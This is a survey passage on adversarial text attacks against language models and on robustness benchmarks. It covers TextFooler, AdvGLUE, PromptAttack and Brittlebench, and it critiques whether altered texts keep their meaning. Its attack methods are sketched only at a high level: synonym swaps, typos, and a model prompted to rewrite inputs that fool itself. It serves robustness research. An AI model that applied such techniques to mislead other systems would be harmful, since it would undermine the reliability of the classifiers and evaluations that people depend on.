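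## Human annotation: does the altered text keep its meaning?

A rewrite that turns a false claim into a true one can still get a high automatic similarity score, so researchers also ask people to read the altered texts. Some ask annotators whether the altered text means the same as the original, some ask them to do the model's task on it, and some only ask whether it is well written. An attack can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

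### Asking about meaning, and asking for the answer

For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) object that readers asked this kind of question may call two sentences similar because they differ in only a few words, even when those words change the meaning.

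"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack that searches with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. In one successful TextFooler attack, a film described as a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original.

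A low rating for meaning doesn't show how often the correct answer changed, since an edit can alter the meaning without changing the answer, as with the pie dish and the ham dish. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. To measure validity, researchers have to ask annotators to do the task themselves.

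*AdvExpander* (2020) tested whether altered texts keep their meaning by having three paid workers judge each one. On Quora question pairs that TextFooler had altered, human accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) had volunteers label texts from its own attack that had fooled the model, 200 from each of two datasets. Their labels matched the original ones for 77% of the news texts and 84% of the MNLI pairs.

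People also disagree with the official labels of unaltered texts, so these percentages should be compared with a baseline. When Wang and colleagues tested the annotators for *Adversarial GLUE* on 100 unaltered MNLI pairs, the majority vote matched the official label for only 85. The 84% above may therefore fall short of 100% only because of the usual disagreement about MNLI, although the two figures come from different groups of annotators.

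### How AdvGLUE selected its texts

*Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE, involved the largest annotation effort of this kind. Its examples come from 14 sources, including five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and CompAttack. CompAttack is almost SemAttack under an earlier name, since it minimizes the same objective and uses the same three kinds of candidates. Five more methods change or extend whole sentences, and the other four sources are collections of examples written by people or generated from handmade templates.

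The texts went through these stages:

1. Wang and colleagues took sentences from GLUE's development sets, sampling 1,000 cases where a set was large, and attacked three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved pretraining) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an altered text only if it also fooled the two surrogates it wasn't made against.
3. They applied the 15% limit on changed words to the word-level texts and kept the sentence-level texts with the highest BERTScore.
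4. Five annotators labelled each remaining text. It stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed and their answer was the original one.

The annotators worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, they had to label at least 17 of 20 unaltered examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, between 33 and 70 passed, with the fewest on MNLI.

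Two measures summarize the losses. The curated success rate is the share of originally well-classified texts for which the attack succeeded and the altered text survived every stage. The filter rate is the share of successes that did not survive:

$$\text{filter rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{curated success rate}}{\text{attack success rate}}.$$

On SST-2, the eight automatic attacks that went through this process had an average success rate of 63.48% and an average curated rate of 6.47%. On the Quora pairs, these averages were 42.28% and 1.99%. No attack had a curated rate above 11% on any task.

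### What a 90% filter rate contains

Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that around 90% of the altered texts either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators as well. The filter rate doesn't support this, because it also counts texts that no annotator saw. They state in the body of the paper that the two automatic filters removed around 60–80% of the examples, and the breakdown in their appendix gives a higher share. The table averages this share over the five word-level attacks.

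| Of every 100 successful altered texts | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't fool all three surrogates | 61.5 | 41.4 | 56.0 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| Changed too many words | 16.0 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.0 |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Annotators agreed on a different answer | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

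Annotators therefore saw only 15 to 23 of every 100 successful attacks. They agreed on a new answer for three to six of these, which is the only direct evidence here that an edit changed the right answer. For another six to nine, they didn't agree enough to settle the right answer.

Of the texts that annotators saw, 53% to 71% failed, depending on the task, which is still a poor result for the attacks. Judging by the majority votes on unaltered texts, at least 5% to 15% would have failed without an attack, so the edits did real damage. But the evidence shows only that more than half of the texts that reached the annotators failed, which is a much weaker claim than that 90% of all texts failed.

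It's hard to say how annotators would have judged the discarded texts. The transfer filter probably favours texts whose meaning changed. If an edit turns a negative review into a positive one, all three surrogates should classify it as positive, and the text counts as fooling all of them. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect, since it removes the most heavily edited texts. It is also crude, because one changed word in a six-word sentence is already 17%.

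The filter rate also hides large differences between the attacks. On SST-2 it is 90.0% for TextBugger and 90.6% for TextFooler, which makes them look equally bad. The appendix figures allow a better comparison, the percentage of the texts seen by annotators that passed:

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 78 | 65 | 74 | 46 | 55 |
| TextFooler | 37 | 22 | 43 | 25 | 29 |
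| BERT-ATTACK | 48 | 20 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| SememePSO | 35 | 23 | 33 | 28 | 29 |
| CompAttack | 50 | 17 | 41 | 29 | 26 |

The automatic filters removed most of TextBugger's texts, but people could usually still read the rest. Attacks that rely on real words were much worse at preserving meaning. BERT-ATTACK has the lowest rate of preserved meaning on the Quora pairs, which makes it more plausible that many of the "errors" on the unfiltered Quora texts in AdvGLUE++ were correct answers.

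### How far the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Let $\bar P$ be the average share of annotator pairs who gave a text the same label, and $\bar P_e$ the share expected by chance, given how often annotators used each label. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. Suppose two labels are equally common, so that $\bar P_e = 0.5$, and five annotators split four to one on every text. Six of the ten pairs of annotators then agree, and kappa is only 0.2.

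| Fleiss' kappa | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Altered texts before selection | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Altered texts after selection | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The drop in agreement from the first row to the second is the informative change, because the same pool of qualified workers agreed far less once an attack had edited the text. Agreement recovers in the last row mostly because Wang and colleagues had removed every text on which fewer than four annotators agreed. On MNLI and RTE, it even exceeds agreement on the unaltered texts, which had not been filtered this way.

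The "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% that they report for the finished benchmark has the same problem. They treat one randomly chosen annotator's answer as the prediction and the majority's answer as the truth. Since at least four of the five annotators agree on every text, the expected accuracy is at least 80%, however strange the text is.

Some errors got through anyway. One Quora pair in the benchmark originally asked "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and whether one can learn it at 24, so the questions differed. The paraphrasing program SCPN rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The questions now appear to ask the same thing, but the benchmark still labels the pair "not equivalent" and counts "equivalent" as a mistake.

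Handwritten rules can also fail to preserve meaning. AdvFever's rules for generating equivalent sentences turned a reviewer's bet that the video game is more fun than the film into a sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film". AdvFever's success rate was only 0.3% to 6.6%, so the surrogates handled most such texts correctly.

Annotators never checked another 1,760 (35%) of the 4,978 texts in the test set. These texts either have added distractors or were written by people, and Wang and colleagues consider them valid by construction or because of earlier annotation. This is reasonable for the texts with distractors, because all the original words remain.

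### Scores on AdvGLUE

Of the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2021, DeBERTa-Large did best, averaging 60.86 on AdvGLUE compared with 92.67 on GLUE. ALBERT-XXLarge scored 59.22 on AdvGLUE, T5-Large 56.82, RoBERTa-Large 50.21, ELECTRA-Large 41.69 and BERT-Large 33.68. All six had scored between 85 and 94 on GLUE.

BERT scored below random guessing, largely because of how the texts were selected. Every automatically altered text had to fool three surrogate models, one BERT and two based on RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that differed from the surrogates only in their fine-tuning. ELECTRA's score is better evidence of a shared weakness, because ELECTRA wasn't a surrogate and still scored lower than RoBERTa.

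Training methods meant to improve robustness helped little. SMART raised RoBERTa's average score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average by only 0.3 points, and InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2.

| Source of the texts | Test texts | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours (TextFooler) | 431 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 65.1 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 74.9 |
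| Masked-model predictions (BERT-ATTACK) | 324 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| Sememes (SememePSO) | 496 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Combined functions (CompAttack) | 362 | 33.9 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Changed syntax | 672 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Added distractors | 1,013 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| CheckList: negation and time | 303 | 16.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| StressTest: numbers | 194 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 52.1 |
| ANLI: written to fool models | 193 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
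| Jia and Liang's misleading sentences | 57 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |

ANLI caused the largest or nearly the largest drop for every one of these models. But people wrote its texts from scratch, over several rounds, to find statements that a model would misjudge, rather than making small edits to existing text. One example pairs a short biography of a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of Vogue Italia with the hypothesis that she lives in Italy. If a language model answers no, its mistake is in reasoning about what the text leaves open and has little to do with an altered word. The drop from 92.67 to 60.86 therefore combines the effects of perturbation and harder questions.

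Among the automatic edits, distractors hurt performance most and were also the least likely to have changed the right answer. Typos were the most damaging word-level edit for BERT but the least damaging for DeBERTa.

### SemAttack's readers

Wang and colleagues report much better results for SemAttack. They showed annotators 50 unaltered Yelp reviews and 50 that the targeted attack had altered, and asked them to choose the correct rating. Annotators' accuracy was 95.6% on the unaltered reviews and 93.9% on the altered ones, while BERT got every altered review wrong. For Chinese news headlines, human accuracy was 94.0% on unaltered text and 93.7% on altered text. The researchers conclude that the attack barely affects human judgement.

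The annotators' task was easy, though, because they saw only two labels, the correct one and the attacker's target, and on Yelp the target was the opposite extreme. For a four-star review, they chose between four stars and one. If an edit had turned it into a three-star review, most people would still have chosen four, and the test would have missed the change. BERT had to choose among all five ratings, or among 14 categories for the headlines, so its scores aren't comparable with the human ones.

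The sample is also small. The 1.7-point difference on Yelp is less than one review in 50. If each review counts as one observation, the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about ten points. The paper reports far smaller error figures, 0.0006 and 0.0010, and calls them standard deviations. That label can't be right if each of the 21 graduate students who did the English task judged all 50 reviews, because a single answer changes a person's accuracy by 0.02. The figures would make sense as variances, with standard deviations of two to three points.

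CompAttack, which is nearly the same method, did worse on AdvGLUE. Annotators passed half of the CompAttack texts they saw on SST-2 and only 17% on MNLI. The stricter rule explains part of the gap, since two dissenting answers disqualify a text. Length probably matters too, because a Yelp review is long and usually repeats its opinion, so a reader can ignore one odd word. In a short inference pair, that word may decide the answer.

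Wang and colleagues also had five annotators rate the language of 100 altered reviews per attack from 1 to 5.

| Attack on Yelp | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 3.337 | 1.650 |
| TextFooler | 3.361 | 1.326 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 3.513 | 1.280 |
| SemAttack | 3.524 | 1.584 |

SemAttack ranks first, 0.011 ahead of BERT-ATTACK. With 500 ratings per attack and deviations this large, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.09, so the ratings don't show that either attack preserves meaning better. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite them as a sign that BERT-ATTACK changes meaning more.

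Even with a larger sample, the ratings couldn't show whether the altered text kept its meaning. The instructions asked annotators to rate "the sentence" for coherence, fluency and grammar, not to compare it with the original. Replacing a word with its antonym can leave all three intact. There is also no rating for unaltered reviews, so it isn't clear whether 3.5 is low. HotFlip could use any word in the vocabulary and still came within 0.2 of the top score, which suggests that the ratings reflected little of what the attacks did.

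### Filtering without readers

Annotation is slow and expensive, and an automatic filter is the obvious substitute. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, applied one to AdvGLUE++, the set of texts made against open chat models, and to the texts from their own attack, PromptAttack. Let $h_{\text{word}}$ be the share of words changed and $h_{\text{BERT}}$ the BERTScore of the altered text against the original. The filter is

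$$g(x, x') = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x, x') \le \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{BERT}}(x, x') \ge \tau_2, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A text that fails the filter reverts to its original form. For AdvGLUE++, Xu and colleagues set $\tau_1$ to 15% and required no minimum BERTScore. They did not filter AdvGLUE because its texts had already been screened.

With the filter, AdvGLUE++ fooled the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on an average of only 6.64% of the texts the model had first classified correctly. Without the filter, the rate in Xu and colleagues' test was 39.23%. The filter therefore accounts for most of the gap between the 6.64% rate and the first results for AdvGLUE++, in which the same version of GPT-3.5 got between 40% and 51% of the texts wrong, depending on the surrogate.

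Different ways of counting could explain the rest. The first results include texts that GPT-3.5 would have misclassified anyway, while Xu and colleagues' rate leaves them out. If GPT-3.5 got 87% of the clean texts right (an assumption, but a plausible one), a success rate of 39.23% over those corresponds to

$$1 - 0.87 \times (1 - 0.3923) \approx 47\%$$

over all texts, in the middle of the original range. The prompts matter less here. Xu and colleagues averaged over four, with and without worked examples and with the task phrased in two ways, and GPT-3.5's rate on the filtered texts varied by less than four points on any dataset. For the much smaller Llama2-7B the choice of prompt was decisive. On one half of MNLI, AdvGLUE fooled it 39% of the time with one prompt and 86% with another.

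The 6.64% success rate doesn't by itself show that GPT-3.5 resists valid attacks. When an altered text fails the filter, the model receives the original, answers correctly again, and the attempt counts as a failed attack. The rate could therefore be low because few texts passed or because the ones that passed rarely misled the model. If the texts that passed were as misleading as the rest, a pass rate of 17% would produce 6.64%. Telling these explanations apart requires the success rate among the texts that passed, which can't be worked out from the combined figure alone.

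Xu and colleagues call success rates without the filter meaningless, and some of the discarded texts support this view. One headline, about the band Phish holding its final concert in Vermont, became "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green". So little can be inferred from this text that a wrong answer isn't evidence of a flaw in the model. But a 15% limit restricts the amount of editing, which only indirectly reflects the change in meaning, so it also discards readable texts with two typos in ten words.

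PromptAttack has the target model write the attack on itself, using nine instructions, three each for changing characters, words and whole sentences. On GPT-3.5, each instruction used alone succeeded between 3% (synonyms) and 15% (changed letters) of the time on average. The full attack tries all nine and keeps the successful text with the highest BERTScore, which raises the average to 42.5%. Adding five examples to each instruction raises it to 48.3%, compared with 25.5% for AdvGLUE. But PromptAttack gets up to nine attempts per text against the model being tested, while AdvGLUE is a fixed set of texts made against older models.

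PromptAttack keeps a sentence-level rewrite only if its BERTScore is at least about 0.93, the average for AdvGLUE's texts. It isn't clear that this filter keeps the correct answer the same. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a negative review calls a film "a triple-espresso endurance challenge". The rewrite adds "exhilarating" before "triple-espresso", and GPT-3.5 changes its answer to "positive", which is hard to call a mistake. Adding examples to the attack instruction raised the success rate for changing a sentence's structure from 18% to 49% on film reviews, but on most other tasks the rate stayed about the same or fell. The examples may have encouraged rewrites that also change the tone, which would matter only in tasks where the model has to judge tone.

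### Building the readers' standard into the attack

Morris and colleagues used human judgement earlier in the process, surveying people to find how similar two words, or two sentences, had to be before readers generally agreed that the meaning was the same. They then added these stricter thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler, leaving its search unchanged. The adjusted attack, TFAdjusted, checks the constraints at every step, so it can try another replacement when one fails, whereas a filter applied afterward can only discard the text.

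Readers judged that TFAdjusted's texts preserved the meaning better, and they noticed the changes less. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The higher rate includes many texts that readers would reject. The lower rate probably understates how often a valid adversarial text exists, because strict thresholds also block some harmless edits. The edits that still succeed can be very small. In one example, a reviewer advises people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" makes BERT rate the advice as positive.

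Morris and colleagues also trained models on the altered texts. Training on TextFooler's texts lowered the models' accuracy, but training on TFAdjusted's did not. This would be expected if many of TextFooler's texts no longer matched their labels.

The constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the published rate for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's was more successful.

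## Random edits: measurements on recent models

Attack success rates reflect the worst edits a search can find. Researchers estimate how often typos and rewording cause a model to make errors in ordinary use by sampling edits with a fixed rule, without using the model's answers, and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

The two approaches can give very different error rates for the same model. Suppose every allowed edit has a 1% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. A random edit causes an error 1% of the time, but a search that can try $k$ edits finds an error with probability $1 - 0.99^k$. For the roughly 320 WordNet substitutions available in an average Yelp review, that probability is 96%. The effects of real edits aren't independent, because some texts are much easier to break than others, so the gap is usually smaller.

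### What Brittlebench changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies 15 such edits to the questions in existing benchmarks. A team led from Meta published the paper in March and revised it in October.

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted stop words (such as "the" and "of"); merged words; split words; runs of spaces; spaces around punctuation |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
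| Augmentation | A persona for the model to adopt; an emotional appeal; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New words, new syntax or free rewriting, all by GPT-4o |

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs, and GSM8K, in which it solves school maths problems. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to minimal), and six open ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

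By default, the random edits give each word a 50% chance of getting a typo. For comparison, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites research in which roughly 14% of health searches contained any typo. The measured losses from typos therefore reflect very careless typing.

### Whether the questions keep their answers

Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the official answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 edited questions, 100 for each combination of the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted stop words, merges and splits). It found that five questions had lost crucial information and the other 99.8% had kept all of it. In those five, the edit had damaged words like "greater than" or deleted a small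 word that linked two quantities.

Three experts also judged 35 questions per combination and seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. They agreed with one another 89.2% of the time. If that figure is an average over pairs, at least 5% of their individual judgements reported a problem, because two experts disagree only when one reports a problem and the other doesn't. GPT-5's rate was far lower, at 0.2%, and the difference matters when the measured losses are only a few points.

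### How much accuracy the edits cost

The next table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for the most harmful edit in each group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
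| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

These are the worst edits, so their results overstate the typical loss. The average word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 3.2 points and GPT-5's by about 5.5. Even the worst word-level edit gave a performance drop rate of only 8% for Claude and 13% for GPT-5.

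Six benchmarks are also too few to rank the two models with confidence. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level edit ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

| Points lost to each word-level edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 |
| Deleted stop words | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.99 |
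| Runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

Inserting runs of spaces reduced Claude's performance the most. The edit adds up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. This splits many words but keeps the letters in order, and a patient reader can still piece them together.

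GPT-5's losses were surprisingly similar across very different edits. It lost 3.5 to 3.8 points to merging, splitting and punctuation spacing, while the other three models lost much less to those edits. It lost 4 to 5.7 points to each augmentation and paraphrase. The similarity might mean that something other than the edits caused the losses, such as a difference between the clean run and the edited ones, but it isn't clear why padding would then be the exception.

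### Losses that come from the answer's format

For multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model placed it inside a particular tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5% on the clean questions and 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded them. When the prompt also included worked examples, the quotation marks reduced its score to 10.7%. This is well below chance, so the model almost certainly failed to use the required format in many of its answers. Such failures would still be a nuisance for a user, but they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the question.

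The word-level edits reduced HumanEval scores to nearly zero. Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the edits into their programs, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", and a program with a broken variable name doesn't run even if its logic is right.

Copying can't explain the GSM8K results. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points, and the augmentation edits raised Llama's score by almost 12 points.

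### More edits, and changes in rank

Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of edits per prompt. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops.

Combining two different edits usually did more damage than either one alone. In a test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. The order mattered too, since the second edit acts on text that the first has already changed. This was a case study of one fairly small model, so frontier models may respond differently to the same pairs.

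A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any change, even two nearly tied models trading places. Spearman's rank correlation is more informative because it reflects how much the ranking changed. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap. Without worked examples, the average correlation between the clean and edited rankings was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. The last two edits, both forms of padding, disturbed the order most, partly because they affected the models so unequally.

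### Separating hard questions from harmful wordings

A model that scores 75% might always fail the same quarter of the questions, or different questions depending on their wording. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by splitting the variance of the model's scores.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the average score on item $i$ over all its wordings, and $\bar p$ the average over everything. Each score's distance from the overall average has two parts:

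$$Y_{ij} - \bar p = (p_i - \bar p) + (Y_{ij} - p_i).$$

Now square both sides and average over all items and wordings. The product of the two parts averages to zero, because the deviations $Y_{ij} - p_i$ cancel out within each item. A score that is always 0 or 1 and has an average of $p_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so for $n$ items the result is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)}_{\text{wording part}}.$$

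Brittleness is the wording part divided by the total. Take two items under four wordings:

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |

The overall average is 0.75, so the total variance is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The item part is $(0.25^2 + 0.25^2)/2 = 0.0625$, and the wording part is $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$. Brittleness is $0.125/0.1875$, or two thirds.

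Brittleness across the six benchmarks was roughly half for most of the open models. It was lower for the commercial models, but still above a quarter.

Brittleness is a share of variance, though, so a very accurate model can still score high. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 items correctly under all four wordings and misses the last item under one of them. Its accuracy is 99.75%, but its brittleness is 75%, because almost all of its small variance comes from that one error. Brittleness also depends on the edits, and a harsher set would raise it, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set.

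Romanou and colleagues also ran each question only once per wording. The scores 1, 0, 1, 0 could come from two harmful wordings, or from a model that answers item 2 randomly however it is worded. A single run can't distinguish these. Any randomness is counted in the wording part, so the published shares are upper limits on the effect of wording. Repeated runs would allow a third term for variation between identical prompts.

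The same calculation works for a benchmark if the parts are summed over models. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from wording, while on the other four benchmarks most of it came from the items. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves wording as the main difference. Guessing could also produce this pattern. Small changes in the prompt can change the answer of a model that doesn't know which option is right and picks almost at random, and GPQA's graduate-level questions should lead to a lot of guessing.

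### Synonyms compared with syntax

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In the first, a Llama 3.3 70B model replaced words with synonyms. In the second, a parser found sentences that allowed a particular grammatical change, such as active to passive, and the same Llama model made the change. They tested the models on MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50.

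| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | Loss from syntax | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's $\tau$, which equals 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that change order. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped, and 0.87 means about 16. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle based on the lower values. These swaps matter to someone choosing between two closely ranked models, but at least 93% of the pairs kept their order in every test. MMLU had by far the largest loss, but its ranking barely changed because most of the models lost similar amounts.

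The MMLU result is hard to reconcile with Brittlebench's findings. Synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 9.3 points, while GPT-4o's paraphrases with new words lowered its scores on Brittlebench's six benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points. One likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues also let the rewriting model change the answer options. In their example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the edit removes the term that the question tests. On SQuAD, where the instructions required the answer's wording to stay the same, the loss was less than half as large.

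Kostić and colleagues report no human check that the questions kept their meaning. The 7.72 points therefore reflect both sensitivity to synonyms and damage to the questions, in unknown proportions.

Romanou and colleagues also suggest that the losses they measured may be small because models process model-written text more easily. The MMLU results give this little support, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote the synonym edits and still lost about as much as other models of similar accuracy.

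### Imperfect clinical text

Joshi's study reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a BERT-based model for medical text, on judging the sentiment of tweets and classifying medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about clinical notes. The edits introduced typos, replaced words with ones that sound alike ("heel" for "heal") or deleted words, each at three levels of intensity. In 151 of 270 cases (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value.

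The 270 cases include several measures of the same test, such as accuracy and F1. Joshi also gives a breakdown of 72 cases, which matches the number of distinct tests. In that breakdown, 56% were again stable or better, but 7% improved, compared with 14% of the 270. Performance dropped by more than half in four of the 72, all after deletions. Some of those failures may be unavoidable, because deleting up to half of the words in a medical note can remove the answer.

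At least one of the improvements came from a doubtful label. An abstract about gallbladder cancer was officially labelled "digestive system disease", and the model called it a neoplasm (a tumour), which is also true. When an edit garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model could no longer read the most important word, so it gave the official answer and scored better.

Much of the difference in tone between this study and Brittlebench comes from their different thresholds for stability. By Joshi's 5% rule, Claude Opus 4.5 would be stable or better under 12 of Brittlebench's 15 edits, and GPT-5 under five. Claude's count of 12 doesn't show that the model lost 6.49 points under its worst edit.

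### Which edits do the most harm

Edits that damage or remove words generally lower performance more than edits that rearrange a sentence. Typos and deleted stop words were among the most harmful edits in Brittlebench, and deletions were the most harmful in Joshi's study. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms were more harmful than new syntax, and they note that word-level changes were also the most harmful in PromptRobust, an earlier benchmark of edited instructions. However, synonyms lowered MMLU performance a great deal in one study and had almost no effect on most models in the other.

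As with TextFooler, the same name can refer to different edits. A "typo" condition affects about half of the words in Brittlebench, between 10% and 50% of the characters in Joshi's study, and 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), which tests open models on misspelled exam questions. *perturber* (2026) argues that small differences between implementations make results from separate studies impossible to compare directly, so it presents a catalogue of 68 precisely defined edits. Figures cited for the same study can also differ. *perturber* cites a maximum loss of 12% for Brittlebench, while the revised Brittlebench gives about 21%.

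### Whether size or reasoning helps

Larger models were somewhat more robust to Brittlebench's word-level edits. The most damaging edit lowered scores by 9.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B, and by 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for its 70B version. This is a modest gain for eight or nine times as many parameters. Larger models were not consistently more robust to padding, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B's.

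Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered larger models' scores more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop in score) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). Guessing partly explains the MMLU correlation. Synonyms can barely lower the score of a model that is already near the 25% expected from guessing, and the smallest models tested scored at or below that level.

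The Gemma 3 models lost similar shares of their margin over guessing, although the raw drops make the 27B model look much more fragile than the 1B model. The 1B model lost 2.7 points from a starting score of 38.8%, which was 13.8 points above guessing, while the 27B model lost 9.5 points from 76.5%, or 51.5 above guessing. Each lost between 18% and 20% of its margin, and the 4B and 12B models were within a percentage point of that range.

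Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The perturbations were typos, runs of spaces and deleted stop words.

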